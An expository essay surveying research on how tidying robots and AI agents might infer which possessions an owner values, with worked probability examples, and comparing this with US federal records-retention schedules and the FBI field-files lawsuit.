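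These results don't cleanly compare the two kinds of evidence, because the programs also differed in other ways. The 37% program was a small specialised model, while the other two used the language model GPT-4. The 44% program was given only one of each person's five past arrangements, while the 59% program was given all five. A single stray object, such as a coffee mug in the fridge, could also distort the best program's estimate of what the person preferred, which would matter in a real house.

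*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) asks a model to choose a preference from a fixed list, given the person's past behaviour, the instruction and a description of the scene. According to *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025), programs that learn from scenes usually capture an overall preference without revealing which factors shaped it. This is a particular drawback for discarding, because the owner can easily correct a mistake if an agent can explain, for example, that it kept a recording because of the funeral papers beside it.

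### How people read physical traces

People make such inferences all the time, and psychologists have tested whether they do it by reconstructing events. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed 40 people 23 simple maps of rooms. Each room had up to three doors, three possible destinations and a pile of cookie crumbs that someone had dropped on the way to one of them. Participants judged where the person was going and, if there was more than one door, which one they had used.

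The researchers compared these judgements with a model that, like RLSP, adds up possible pasts:

P(crumbs | door, destination) = the sum of P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, destination) over all paths

The first term describes how likely a path is to leave the crumbs where they are, and the second assumes that people take efficient routes. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.94 with the participants' average judgements, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A rival model that used only simple features, such as the distance from the crumbs to each destination, reached 0.49.

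In a second experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and destinations in their drawings matched the first group's judgements with a correlation of 0.89. This supports the view that people imagine what happened and then work out what the person wanted. A third experiment showed two piles of crumbs and asked whether one or two people had been there. The model matched these answers less well, with a correlation of 0.76, and because there were only 15 maps, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.91.

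The correlations measure how closely people agreed with the model, not how often they would be right about a real room. The researchers had also told the first group that everyone walked directly to one of the three destinations, and an agent has no such assurance about the owner of a spare room. The third experiment gives another reason to work out whose things are whose first, because even the number of people involved can be hard to infer.

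It also matters whether an action would leave a trace. In *What happened here?*, Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger studied how children use this knowledge. Lifting an upside-down cup of rice will probably leave grains on the table, but somebody can lift a cup of large stones and put it back without leaving a sign. A clean table is therefore good evidence that nobody has lifted the rice, but poor evidence about the stones. Similarly, the owner could have listened to the 2014 recording many times on another device without leaving a trace on the laptop.

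In a review of this research, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) report that people normally take order as a sign that somebody has been there, but that this tendency can disappear or even reverse if a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. On laptops and phones, software often produces order automatically. If a phone sorted the three near-identical photos into an album called "June 2019", the album is no evidence that the owner cares about them. If the owner made an album called "for Grandma" and put one of the three in it, the agent has a good idea which one to keep.

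### Survival as evidence

At a minimum, the arrangement of a room or folder shows which items are still there. An item's presence is stronger evidence that someone values it if an unwanted item would probably have been discarded.

Suppose a home once contained 1,000 items and the owner valued 300 of them, or 30% (these numbers are invented). A valued item has a 95% chance of surviving, which leaves 285. If the owner regularly clears out unwanted things, only 20% of the other 700 survive, or 140. The owner then values 285 of the 425 remaining items, or 67%. On a disk where storage is free, 90% of the unwanted items might survive, or 630. The owner then values 285 of the 915 remaining items, or 31%, so knowing that an item survived barely changes the original estimate of 30%.

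| | Valued items left | Unwanted items left | Chance that a surviving item is valued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner clears out unwanted things | 285 | 140 | 67% |
| Storage is free | 285 | 630 | 31% |

Even an item that somebody deliberately kept may not be what they thought it was, like the wrong reel in the retired engineer's garage.

The same home can contain items the owner has sorted through and items they haven't. Suppose that the owner clears out thoroughly, but there is a 50% chance that they never opened a particular box. Everything in an unopened box survives, so a valued item in that box has a 97.5% chance of surviving and an unwanted one has a 60% chance. Finding an item there then raises the estimated probability that the owner values it only from 30% to 41%. Dust, old packing tape or a removal company's label may help the agent judge whether anybody has looked inside.

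An agent can't learn these survival rates by looking only at what is left. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) makes a similar point about drug discovery, where an archive of the molecules that passed earlier selection can't by itself show how common a type was among those first proposed. Similarly, a folder of 425 files may be what remains of 1,000 after a severe clear-out, or of 450 after a light one. To tell the difference, the agent needs evidence of what was discarded, such as a deletion log, a recycle bin or messages arranging trips to the tip.

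The agent must also avoid counting survival twice. The prior of 0.3 describes the items before anybody cleared them out. Khan and colleagues, however, asked people about files in their cloud accounts that had already survived any deleting by their owners. If the agent takes its prior from such a survey, it should not then raise that prior because a file has survived.

Signs of effort are usually more informative than survival. Suppose the owner values 300 of another 1,000 items, all still in the house, and that people label 20% of the things they value and 1% of the things they don't. Then 60 valued items and 7 others have labels, so a labelled item has a 90% chance of being valued. The other 240 valued items make up 26% of the 933 unlabelled ones. A date and a child's name on the back of the drawing would therefore be a strong reason to keep it, while a blank back would lower the estimated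 chance that the owner values it only from 30% to 26%.

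## What tidying robots learn, and why placing is not discarding

Roboticists have mostly used the arrangement of a room to decide where the next object should go, such as which shelf to put a mug on. Programs now do this fairly well, and at least one can also identify objects that don't belong in the arrangement. A robot clearing a spare room must instead decide whether the owner still wants the mug.

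### Learning from other people's shelves

A robot that has seen little of its owner's home can borrow from what it knows about other people's homes. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, adapted the method that online shops use to recommend products. For each pair of objects, they recorded whether a person keeps the two together (1) or apart (0). They predicted the missing answers with a sum:

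predicted answer = overall average + adjustment for the pair + adjustment for the person + match between person and pair

The adjustment for the pair covers habits that most people share, such as keeping salt with pepper. The match depends on one short list of numbers for the pair and another for the person's taste, both of which the program learns from everyone's answers. People who sort by shape should end up with similar lists. To learn a new owner's list, the robot looks at which objects already share a shelf, or asks about a few well-chosen pairs. It then divides the objects among the shelves, separating as few well-matched pairs as it can.

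In one test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. When the program was given a person's answers for 300 of the 325 possible pairs, it exactly reproduced that person's boxes 80% of the time. Two programs that used the average across everyone did so 56% and 58% of the time. With only 100 pairs, the first program's success rate fell to 55%.

The method depends on many people owning the same things, and nobody else owns the child's drawing. For a toy that no participant had sorted, Abdo and colleagues had the program look for similar toys in shop catalogues and sort the new one the same way. It chose the right box 83% of the time, but it made no prediction for a torch because it found no similarity in the catalogues between the torch and the other toys. Making no prediction was sensible given the lack of evidence, and the program should do the same with the drawing, which no shop sells.

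*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) models whole arrangements instead of pairs. One neural network compresses a person's desk or dining table into a short list of numbers, and a second uses the list to predict a position for every object. The list is too short to store each position separately, so the networks tend to learn habits that affect many objects at once, such as left-handedness. The researchers trained the networks on arrangements from 67 people and asked eight others to score the results for tidiness from 0 to 10. The networks' reconstructions averaged 8.76, while exact copies of the participants' own arrangements averaged 8.51.

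With eight people, that difference could easily be due to chance. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that people place things slightly carelessly and that the program corrects this by drawing on other people's arrangements. This is an improvement for forks, but an odd position may be the only sign that an object is special. If a cracked mug stands alone on a shelf because the owner's grandmother used it, a program that treats unusual positions as mistakes will put it with the other mugs.

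Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, set individual taste aside and asked 372 people where objects generally belong. For each object and room, annotators marked the possible places as correct, misplaced (where somebody might find the object before tidying up) or implausible. A place counted as correct if more than half of the annotators marked it correct. A simulated robot then had to explore an unfamiliar house, find the three to five objects that were out of place and move them. The researchers' own robot put 30% of objects in a correct place when it had trained on that kind of object, and 23% when it had not.

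Annotators agreed less about fruit, medicines and packaged food than about tools and stationery. Even so, a robot that knows nothing about its owner can use the majority view of where a lunch box goes. A majority view would be much less useful for deciding whether the owner wants a particular drawing, because the annotators would not know who drew it.

### Rules from a few examples

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, returned to the individual owner and asked for only a handful of examples. Their robot works as follows:

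1. The owner gives examples in writing, such as a yellow shirt in the drawer and a black shirt in the closet.
2. A language model summarises the examples as a rule: light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark ones in the closet.
3. The model lists the categories in the rule, here light-coloured and dark-coloured clothing.
4. An overhead camera finds the nearest object on the floor, and the robot drives up to it and takes a close-up.
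5. An image classifier picks the category that best matches the close-up.
6. The language model uses the rules to choose a container for that category, and to decide whether the robot should place the object in it or toss it in.
7. The robot puts the object away and goes back to step 4, until it finds nothing more on the floor.

In 96 written scenarios, this method chose the right container for 91.2% of objects that the examples had not mentioned. Without the summary in step 2, the figure was 78.5%. When the model had no examples and relied only on common sense, it was 45.6%.

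The physical robot put away 85.0% of 240 objects correctly. The overhead camera missed some objects, the classifier misidentified others, and the arm fumbled a few, but the rules led to the right container every time the robot had identified the category. These scenarios were easier than a real home because their imaginary owners followed consistent rules. Ramachandruni and Chernova found that real people arranged their fridges less consistently than rules like TidyBot's would. One person might put the peanut butter on different shelves on different days. In their tests, a version of TidyBot scored 44% after learning from a single past arrangement.

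This procedure needs no special step for throwing things away. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the containers are a sofa, a drawer, two storage boxes and a recycling bin. The rule sends drinks cans to the bin, which the program treats exactly like the drawer.

That is harmless for cans, but steps 5 and 7 make it risky for anything unusual. The classifier always picks a category from its list, and the robot continues until it finds nothing left on the floor. Suppose the owner's examples put old newspapers in the recycling bin and the model summarised this as a rule about paper. The drawing would match "paper" better than "clothing" or "fruit", so the robot would recycle it. The program would have no way to detect that the owner had said nothing about drawings.

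### Four reasons for putting something somewhere

A rule such as "mugs go on the top shelf" doesn't explain why the owner keeps them there. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, a study from December 2025, tests four possible reasons:

- practicality: the item fits well in that part of the room
- habit: the owner uses it often and wants it within reach
- semantic fit: it belongs with things used for the same task
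- common sense: most people would expect to find it there

Sixty-three people dragged objects into place in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room they arranged one set of objects from scratch and improved one existing layout. After each task they rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and answered twelve questions, three about each reason. The answers fell broadly into the four expected groups, which together accounted for 61% of their variation.

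Three of the reasons were clearly linked to satisfaction. A practicality score one standard deviation higher was associated with about three times the odds of a higher satisfaction rating. The odds ratio was similar for semantic fit and 1.9 for habit. For common sense it was 1.6, but the plausible range was 0.9 to 2.9, so there may be no effect. The same people gave all the answers right after the task, and those who liked a layout may have been more willing to call it practical.

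People also disagreed a great deal about where things should go. The researchers measured the overlap between two people's layouts by dividing the number of placements they shared by the total number of distinct placements in the two layouts. The average was 0.27. Two people who each placed ten objects and agreed on four of them would score 0.25. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), where fewer objects have an obvious place.

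The researchers then used the four reasons to plan layouts:

score of a layout = w₁ × practicality + w₂ × habit + w₃ × semantic fit + w₄ × common sense

The weights came from each person's questionnaire, and a search program looked for a layout with a high score. In tests with four participants who had different priorities, the program put nine, eight, six and four out of ten objects where each participant had put them. In both living rooms it put a cushion in a decorative bowl. Four people are too few to show how well the planner works in general, but the explicit weights make its mistakes easier to investigate than those of a neural network.

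The habit score is higher when the things people use most are the easiest to reach. Frequency of use is a safer guide for placing things than for discarding them, because a misplaced item only means a few extra steps for the owner. One participant thought that less-used items could be stored further away, as many people do with boxes of old photographs.

Both the participants and the planner had to place every object. One participant said they would not store many of the items in a living room, so they had put them on the coffee table. The data show only that the person chose the coffee table, and a program trained on them would learn that this person likes to keep those things there.

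### Leaving an object out of the arrangement

Ramachandruni and Chernova came closer to collecting decisions about what belongs. For PARSEC, their set of 432 real arrangements, they mixed suitable objects with random household items and told people to arrange only the ones they considered relevant. But they didn't test programs on those decisions. Each test removed some objects from a finished arrangement and had the program put them back, so every object the program had to place did belong somewhere.

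APRICOT, a 2024 system for organising a fridge, asks the owner a question when past arrangements leave a preference unclear. A version without the questions scored 53% on PARSEC, but that score doesn't show how much the questions would have helped.

In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (June 2026), Collin and Ayub added the missing option of leaving an object unplaced. Their system, APOLLO, treats "unplaced" as another surface alongside the shelves and tables, so it can predict that an object doesn't belong in the arrangement.

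For each owner and room, a small model learns from five past arrangements. It represents every object and every surface by a list of 32 numbers, and scores each possible placement:

score = object · (surface + neighbours + α × room) + b

"Neighbours" is the average of the lists for the objects already on that surface, "room" summarises all the surfaces, and α sets how much that summary counts for that surface. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The last term, b, is higher for surfaces where people tend to put objects. A cup therefore scores well on a shelf that holds the kinds of things the owner has kept beside cups.

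The model converts the scores into probabilities and compares the top two. If they are close, APOLLO passes the object to a language model. Collin and Ayub used a threshold of 0.05 in their main test, so APOLLO would consult the language model if the probabilities were 40% for a shelf and 37% for a table, but not if they were 60% and 20%.

Collin and Ayub call an "unplaced" answer abstention, but a program can give that answer with high confidence, for example because a vacuum cleaner doesn't belong on a bookshelf. This differs from leaving an item alone because there is too little evidence. When APOLLO's confidence is low, the language model decides, and no item stays where it is simply because both models had low confidence.

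Real data on what people leave unplaced are scarce, so Collin and Ayub used a language model to generate some. Their dataset, APOR, has 30 simulated owners with ten styles, including "exclusionist" owners, who leave most objects unplaced, and "cluttercore" owners, who display nearly everything. Each owner has five rooms and six arrangements of each room. To balance the data, the researchers then randomly removed 60% of the unplaced objects, so the proportion of objects for which "unplaced" is the right answer partly reflects their design choices.

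| Program | All objects | Objects that had a place | Objects the owner left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| Small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

Consulting the language model made APOLLO better at placing objects but worse at leaving them out. Overall, it did one percentage point better than the small model. In the most complicated rooms it did slightly worse, and left out only 38% of the objects it should have, compared with 57% for the small model. Passing a difficult decision to a larger model helps only if the larger model is better at that kind of decision, and here the larger model far too often placed objects that should have been left out.

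One baseline for the overall scores is a program that leaves out every object. It would score roughly 30%, because an average of about 30% of the objects across the ten styles belonged nowhere. That is higher than the language model's 25%, although such a program would never tidy anything. On PARSEC, where every object has a place, APOLLO scored 61% and the best earlier program scored 59%. APOLLO consulted the language model for only 23% of the objects, which made it several times faster.

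Collin and Ayub also tested rooms where some objects were already misplaced, moving one of five placed objects, or two of ten, to the wrong surface before the program began. APOLLO's accuracy fell by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the language model's by at most 1.4. This is encouraging for a spare room, where some things are probably no longer where the owner wanted them. But the researchers didn't score whether a program would move the misplaced objects back, so the test doesn't show whether it can recognise that a room is misleading.

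"Unplaced" also covers objects that a clear-out has to treat differently. The owner might leave an object out of a living-room arrangement because it belongs in the kitchen, is rubbish or is too fragile to display. APOLLO could correctly answer "unplaced" in all three cases without having learned anything about whether to throw the object away.

### The Lego car

Tidying can do damage even when nothing is thrown away. In *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe a robot that has to tidy a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Taking the car apart and putting away the bricks would clear the desk but upset the owner. Most people would see at once that the car should stay as it is, but a robot may not be able to tell from a photograph of the whole desk, especially if a bag hides part of the car.

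Their robot therefore collects more information before it acts. A language model receives a list of the objects and describes how somebody might tidy each one. For the car, it outputs that a toy should be put away but that a model somebody has built should stay on display, so it generates a question about whether the car is made of Lego. It then selects one of five camera angles, the robot takes a close-up, and an image model answers the question. After up to five rounds, the language model selects what to do with each object. The robot left the car intact, threw away a browning, half-eaten banana and kept an unopened drink.

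Kwon and colleagues also tested the method on photographs of 308 objects on 70 cluttered surfaces, with five possible actions for each object. It outperformed a version that asked no questions by an average of 27.7%. The close-ups accounted for less of the gain. A version that asked questions but had only the overall photograph did 6% worse than the full method, which was not a statistically significant difference. In a laboratory test with a real robot, the gap was 18%, but the researchers used only 11 objects and picked ones with an unambiguous right answer.

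The extra information mostly concerned an object's condition, such as whether a cup was empty or a cable plugged in. For the Lego car, it also showed that somebody had put a lot of work into it, which is better evidence of value than the car's presence on the desk. But the robot was recognising skilled work and applying a general norm that people keep such things. Kwon and colleagues contrast the Lego model with a toy car built by a toddler. A parent might be much sorrier to lose the toddler's car. The same norm could fail to protect the child's drawing, because it looks as if it took no effort.

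The owners could have settled such cases, but the researchers didn't ask them. Fifty-one people supplied the photographs, and for each object five other people chose the most suitable action. These annotators agreed 67% of the time on average. Some difficult cases were matters of taste, such as how much dust on a keyboard is too much.

In a small follow-up, the researchers added a sentence about the owner's preference to each of seven questions the program had got wrong. The program then answered six correctly. However, a participant had written those sentences to explain why the annotators' answer differed from the program's. The follow-up therefore shows that a language model can apply a stated preference, but gives no evidence that it can infer one.

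The robot also couldn't open boxes or move clutter aside. Five photographs of a closed box would not show whether it holds the owner's camera charger or useless cables.

### How the tests treat throwing things away

The tests differ in whether a program can discard anything, and in who decides what the right answer is.

| Test | Can the program discard an object? | Who decides what is right? |
|---|---|---|
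| Abdo and colleagues | No, it chooses a box or shelf | The person who sorted the objects |
| Kapelyukh and Johns | No, it chooses a position | The person whose taste it imitates |
| Kant and colleagues | No label marks an object as unwanted | A majority of annotators |
| Wu and colleagues | Only if a bin is one of the containers | Preferences written for each scenario |
| Kwon and colleagues | Only if disposal is one of the options | A majority of five annotators |
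| Ramachandruni and Chernova | No, every tested object has a place | The person who arranged the objects |
| *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* | No, it must place every object once | The person who arranged the objects |
| Collin and Ayub | No, but it can leave an object unplaced | A simulated owner |

None of these tests includes a label for how much an owner cares about an object. The closest measures, tidiness scores and satisfaction ratings, apply to a whole layout. Collin and Ayub mention that some people display the things they love and hide the rest, but the ten styles they tested follow other principles, such as grouping by category or keeping things low enough to reach. Khan and colleagues asked owners which of their own cloud files were worth keeping, and researchers could ask the same about the contents of a cupboard.

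Placement accuracy gives no extra weight to mistakes that throw something away. In TidyBot's example, where jackets go on the sofa and cans in the recycling bin, leaving a can on the sofa counts the same as putting a jacket in the bin. Suppose two robots each handle 100 objects and get ten wrong, so both have a placement accuracy of 90%. The first puts ten objects in the wrong drawers, and the owner spends a minute correcting each mistake. The second puts ten objects the owner wanted in the bin, and the lorry takes them away.

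Robots that sort rubbish avoid most of this difficulty by starting with objects that almost nobody wants. In Kwon and colleagues' laboratory test, the robot looked at each item's condition and chose whether to recycle it, send it to landfill or leave it on the desk. The 2026 robots in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* and *RobotAgentBench* are similar in this respect and follow ready-made tidying or sorting rules. A camera can show that a bottle is empty or a banana half-eaten, and nearly all owners would agree that it can go. These robots are therefore useful in a kitchen, but their success with bottles isn't a good reason to trust them to decide what happens to the drawing.

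### What placement accuracy shows about value

A high score on these tests does show that a program has learned something about a particular person. TidyBot's accuracy doubled when it had a few examples of what the owner wanted, even though the places it chose by common sense alone were usually sensible. An agent that relied only on what people in general keep would probably make similar mistakes about what to discard. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included a wide range of preferences in their scenarios.

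A program can learn where an owner keeps things without learning which of them the owner values. Suppose an owner puts 80% of their cables in one drawer, whether or not they still want them. A program that has learned this habit will predict the place of a new cable correctly 80% of the time. But wanted and unwanted cables are equally likely to be in the drawer, so finding one there doesn't change the estimated probability that the owner wants it. Even if the program predicted the place of every cable correctly, it would be no better at choosing which to throw out.

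Where an object is kept can sometimes show that its owner values it. One of the PARSEC tasks was to decorate a display shelf, and people seldom display things they dislike. A robot that finds the drawing in a frame on that shelf has good reason to keep it. If it finds the drawing in a drawer, it learns much less, since people also put precious things away to protect them from sunlight, dust and small children.

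Programs also have far more examples of placing to learn from than of discarding. An owner puts mugs away every day but may decide only once what to do with a box of a parent's belongings. A robot also can't observe what the owner threw out, because it is no longer in the room.

A fairer test of a clear-out would use a real cupboard. Before the robot started, the owner would say how sorry they would be to lose each item, and the robot would sort everything into boxes marked "keep", "discard" and "unsure" without throwing anything away. The researchers could then report separately how many treasured items ended up in the discard box and how much space the robot would have freed. They would also have to ask some owners again months later, as Khan and colleagues did.

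## Fixing rules in advance: retention schedules

Few owners would agree to rate every item in a cupboard so that a robot could clear it. A retention schedule takes less work, because owners decide only once for each class of things. The US government publishes its schedules, and a lawsuit over one of them shows how such a rule can go wrong.

### One entry, part by part

The US National Archives issues General Records Schedules for records that most federal agencies create, such as bills, staff files and email. Item 010 of the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 1.1* (2014) deals with money:

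| Part of the entry | What item 010 contains |
|---|---|
| Class of records | Records of buying goods and services, paying bills, collecting debts and accounting |
| Event that starts the clock | Final payment or cancellation |
| Keeping period | Six years, or longer if the agency needs the records for its business |
| Disposition | Destruction |
| Legal authority | DAA-GRS-2013-0003-0001 |

The class includes the official copies of contracts, invoices, leases, receipts and ledgers. A separate item lets staff destroy other copies as soon as they stop using them.

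The starting event matters as much as the period. Suppose an agency received an invoice for desks in March 2019 and made the last payment under the contract in March 2024. The agency may destroy the invoice in March 2030, six years after that payment. An agent that counted six years from the invoice date would destroy it five years too early.

The entry cites the statute that generally gives people six years to sue the federal government. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 1.1, Financial Management and Reporting Records* (2024) explains that keeping travel receipts for six years makes them available to government auditors. The retention period is therefore an estimate of how long somebody might call the agency to account, and setting it did not require anyone to judge whether individual records were interesting.

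The code in the last row identifies the approval, which the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2014) dates to 12 June 2014. Anyone who questions the destruction of an invoice can look up who allowed it and on what terms. The rule is still in force. The National Archives' *Current GRS and Related FAQs* lists the schedule as last revised in April 2020, and the revisions under way in 2026 are to other schedules.

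Agencies can adapt the rule. The Department of Energy's *DOE 1.1 Records Disposition Schedule* (2026) uses the same authority but requires records of research subawards and technology-transfer agreements to be kept for 20 years after final payment. It also defines "final payment" to include the paperwork that closes the contract. Even an event that sounds definite may need a definition so that people count the retention period from the same day.

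Four notes deal with exceptions. Files that are unusual for the sums involved, media attention or historical value may be worth keeping permanently, and an agency that thinks it has some should propose a separate schedule for them. The item doesn't permit agencies to destroy accounts concerning American Indians, because the government holds property in trust for them and may need the accounts in court. The Comptroller General, who heads the federal audit office, can require agencies to keep records for up to ten years. Agencies must offer any records from before 1933 to the National Archives before destroying them. A clerk can apply the last three notes by checking a subject, an order or a date, but the first works only if somebody notices that a file is unusual.

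Schedules of this kind date from the 1940s. Before then, federal agencies sought permission to destroy records they had already accumulated, one list at a time. The Records Disposal Act of 1943 let them obtain approval to destroy classes of records they would continue to create, and an amendment in 1945 allowed general schedules for records common to several agencies. This saved a great deal of repeated work, but officials were now approving the destruction of records that did not yet exist.

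### What the rules forbid

A retention schedule gives an agency permission to destroy records. The eCFR's *Unlawful or Accidental Removal, Defacing, Alteration, or Destruction of Records* (2009), part of the government's online edition of its regulations, bans agencies from destroying records except under a schedule that the National Archives has approved or issued. Agencies must treat unscheduled records as permanent, according to the National Archives' *Protecting Permanent Records*, so a clerk who finds a box of unfamiliar papers must keep them and does not have to guess what they are worth.

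A legal hold is an instruction to keep any records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation, even if their scheduled keeping period has run out. A pending freedom-of-information request also suspends destruction. Unlawful destruction can lead to a fine or imprisonment, and an agency that loses records must promptly report what they were, how it happened and what it has done to prevent further losses. A hold might have saved most of the British blood-safety files if officials had imposed one when they learned that the first volume was gone.

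Schedules also limit how long agencies keep records. Under the eCFR's *Implementing Disposition* (2009), approved schedules are mandatory, and once the reason for an extension has passed, the agency must destroy the records as planned. One purpose is privacy, since the government should not hold personal information that it no longer needs. A household has less reason to discard things promptly, although an owner may not want to keep old medical letters longer than necessary.

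The same regulations stop one agency from using a schedule approved for another. If an office takes over another agency's records, those records become unscheduled until the National Archives approves a new rule. Similarly, an owner's rule for old bills does not cover a flatmate's bills.

These rules are changing slowly. The National Archives' *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* includes plans to strengthen the rules on unauthorised destruction and to specify when agencies must replace old schedules, but the existing text on destruction was still in place in mid-August 2026. Its *GRS Status Updates* (2026) listed several revised general schedules as due in July, including those on staff management, employee health and ethics records. The National Archives lists the approvals for these three under 20 to 23 November. Agencies cannot use an approved general schedule until the archives issues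 it in a numbered batch, so an agent that read only the list of approvals could apply a rule too soon.

### The FBI files

All these safeguards work only if whoever approves a schedule knows what the class contains. For about thirty years, the National Archives approved the destruction of FBI files largely on the FBI's word.

In 1946 the FBI received continuing permission to destroy closed files from its field offices, the local branches that carried out investigations. According to Steinwall's *Appraisal and the FBI Files Case* (1986), the FBI had led archivists to believe that headquarters held either duplicates of the files or reports that incorporated their substance. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director until 1972, did not let outsiders read raw files, so the archivists worked from the FBI's descriptions. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (1980), Judge Harold Greene found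 that no archives employee had seen any FBI file between 1946 and 1976. Steinwall's account differs slightly, reporting that archivists examined a few files in 1945 and 1946, but that the FBI had selected them.

The FBI made little use of its permission to destroy files until the mid-1970s. A stronger freedom-of-information law took effect in February 1975, and within two months the FBI asked to destroy more field office files. An archives official later testified that about 710,000 cubic feet of field office material had been destroyed between October 1976 and September 1978. An estimated 300,000 cubic feet remained in 1979.

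Press criticism led the National Archives to check its decision in 1978. A team compared 76 FBI field office files with the matching headquarters files. The archivists chose the categories, but FBI staff chose the files. The team accepted that a field office file might contain something unique, but it found no type of record with research value that the reports to headquarters had not adequately summarised.

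The sample could not support so broad a conclusion. Even if the team had drawn the 76 files at random, they would have had a 47% chance of missing a kind of file that made up 1% of the total. Letting the FBI choose the files made the sample less reliable, because its staff could have picked unusually dull ones, intentionally or not. Even with a larger sample, the team would still have had to decide when a summary was good enough, which depended on who would read it.

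In June 1979 the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, sued alongside historians, journalists and people the FBI had investigated. Judge Greene heard the evidence that October and concluded that the field office files were not duplicates of those at headquarters. Surveillance logs, wiretap records and informants' exact words normally stayed in the field offices, while headquarters received summaries. The field office files on a subject were typically four or five times as bulky. Agents had sent headquarters whatever was "pertinent", which meant useful to the FBI. A researcher studying the FBI's investigation of Martin Luther King would find its conclusions at headquarters but would need the field office files to learn how agents had watched him.

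Some archivists had testified that they could judge the FBI's plans without seeing any of the documents. Greene found this "wholly incredible". He also objected to a 1977 schedule that let FBI clerks decide, by vague criteria, which headquarters files had historical value. He thought the clerks were unlikely to safeguard papers that might embarrass their own agency or support a claim against it.

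He did not find that the FBI was destroying files to hide wrongdoing. He thought it more likely that officials wanted fewer information requests to deal with, but the law did not allow them to destroy records for that reason either.

On 10 January 1980 Greene ordered the FBI to stop destroying files and gave the National Archives 90 days to submit a new plan. According to the American Historical Association, the order required trained archivists and historians to inspect the files first. Greene suggested that the archivists might keep some categories whole, select from others, and approve destroying the rest only after looking at typical examples. He refused to take control of the files himself or appoint someone to supervise them.

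The work took much longer than 90 days. The National Archives set up a task force of 17 people for what it called the most elaborate and expensive appraisal in its history. The plan it filed in November 1981 used statistical sampling, so the FBI no longer decided which files represented the rest. An appeals court accepted that the FBI could summarise much of its investigative material, but only if the summaries took account of historians and the people affected. The National Archives submitted eight schedules to the court, and Greene accepted the result in September 1986, more than six years after his order.

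Steinwall argues that the archivists had mostly followed accepted practice, but that this practice was at fault because it put the government's needs before the public's. The archivist responsible for the FBI's records had cited Schellenberg. This is a fair criticism of Schellenberg's order of priorities, but he also advised archivists to analyse records thoroughly, which they could hardly do without opening them.

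An agent could repeat the FBI's mistake if an owner said, "You can delete the photos on the laptop, they're all on my phone." The owner may be mistaken, perhaps because the phone stores smaller versions or stopped copying photos in 2021. Unlike the archivists, the agent can compare every photo on the laptop with the phone's copy. It should do this before deleting anything, because afterwards nobody will be able to check whether the owner was right.

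### Keeping email according to the sender's job

Classes are harder to apply to email because one inbox may contain a policy decision, a lunch invitation and a newsletter. The National Archives' Capstone approach bases retention on the account holder's job instead of the content of each message. The National Archives issued the first general schedule for this approach in 2015, and the current version dates from January 2023.

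Agencies that use the Capstone approach keep the email of senior officials permanently. They delete most other employees' email after seven years and that of routine support staff after three, unless they need it for longer. The National Archives' *GRS 6.1, Email and Other Electronic Messages Managed Under a Capstone Approach* (2026), a draft revision, puts the number of these senior positions at more than 19,500. Before handing over the accounts, agencies are supposed to remove spam, mass mailings and personal messages as far as they can.

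The method takes little effort because a computer can apply it without reading any messages, and busy officials don't have to file their own. But it uses job title as a proxy for importance. Suppose a junior inspector warns a supervisor that a bridge is unsafe, and the supervisor never passes the message on. No senior official's account contains the warning, so the agency will delete it after seven years unless someone notices it and marks it as permanent. The method also misses the early career of anyone who rises to a senior post, because it permanently keeps only their email from that post. The schedule doesn't cover voicemail, video-meeting chat or collaboration platforms, which need separate rules.

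The National Archives' *Draft General Records Schedule for Agency Review* (2026) would cut the number of permanent positions by an estimated 10%, partly by dropping certain assistants, programme heads and regional officials if their superiors' accounts "substantially" capture their email. This resembles the FBI's claim about headquarters. Agencies would be expected to document the overlap, which is an improvement on 1946, but this will protect records only if somebody compares the accounts. Agencies had until 7 August to comment, and the draft carries a warning that they may not use it yet.

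An agent could apply the same idea to an owner's messages by keeping everything from close relatives and deleting everything from shops. This is a sensible first guess, but it would keep every joke the owner's father forwarded. If the agent also deleted messages from strangers, it could lose the only message from the father's nurse.

### A schedule for the laptop and the spare room

Suppose the owner and the agent agree on a few rules before the clear-out starts. Applied to the six items, they might look like this:

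| Item | Class in the schedule | When the agent may discard it | Does this settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser cache | Temporary files that a program can rebuild | Whenever the browser is closed | Yes |
| 2019 tax return | Tax returns and supporting papers | One year after the tax office's last date for raising questions | Yes, unless there is a hold |
| Box of cables | Cables for devices that have left the home | One year after the device went | Only if someone can identify the cables |
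| Three similar photos | Exact duplicates | Once the agent has checked that another copy opens | No, because the photos differ |
| 2014 voice recording | None | Not under this schedule | No |
| Child's drawing | None | Not under this schedule | No |

The rule for the cache has a federal model in the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023), which lets agencies destroy transitory records when they no longer need them. Transitory records are those that agencies need only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and that play no part in meeting legal or financial obligations or in showing how anyone reached a decision, and a cache meets both conditions almost by design.

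The disposal date for the tax return has to come from the owner's tax authority. The agent cannot use the six-year period in item 010, which covers the government's accounts and excludes taxation. If the tax office opens an enquiry, the agent has to place a hold on the return and all its supporting records. By design, the rule does not account for the return's possible value to a grandchild. An owner who cares about that can exempt one return in ten, or all of them.

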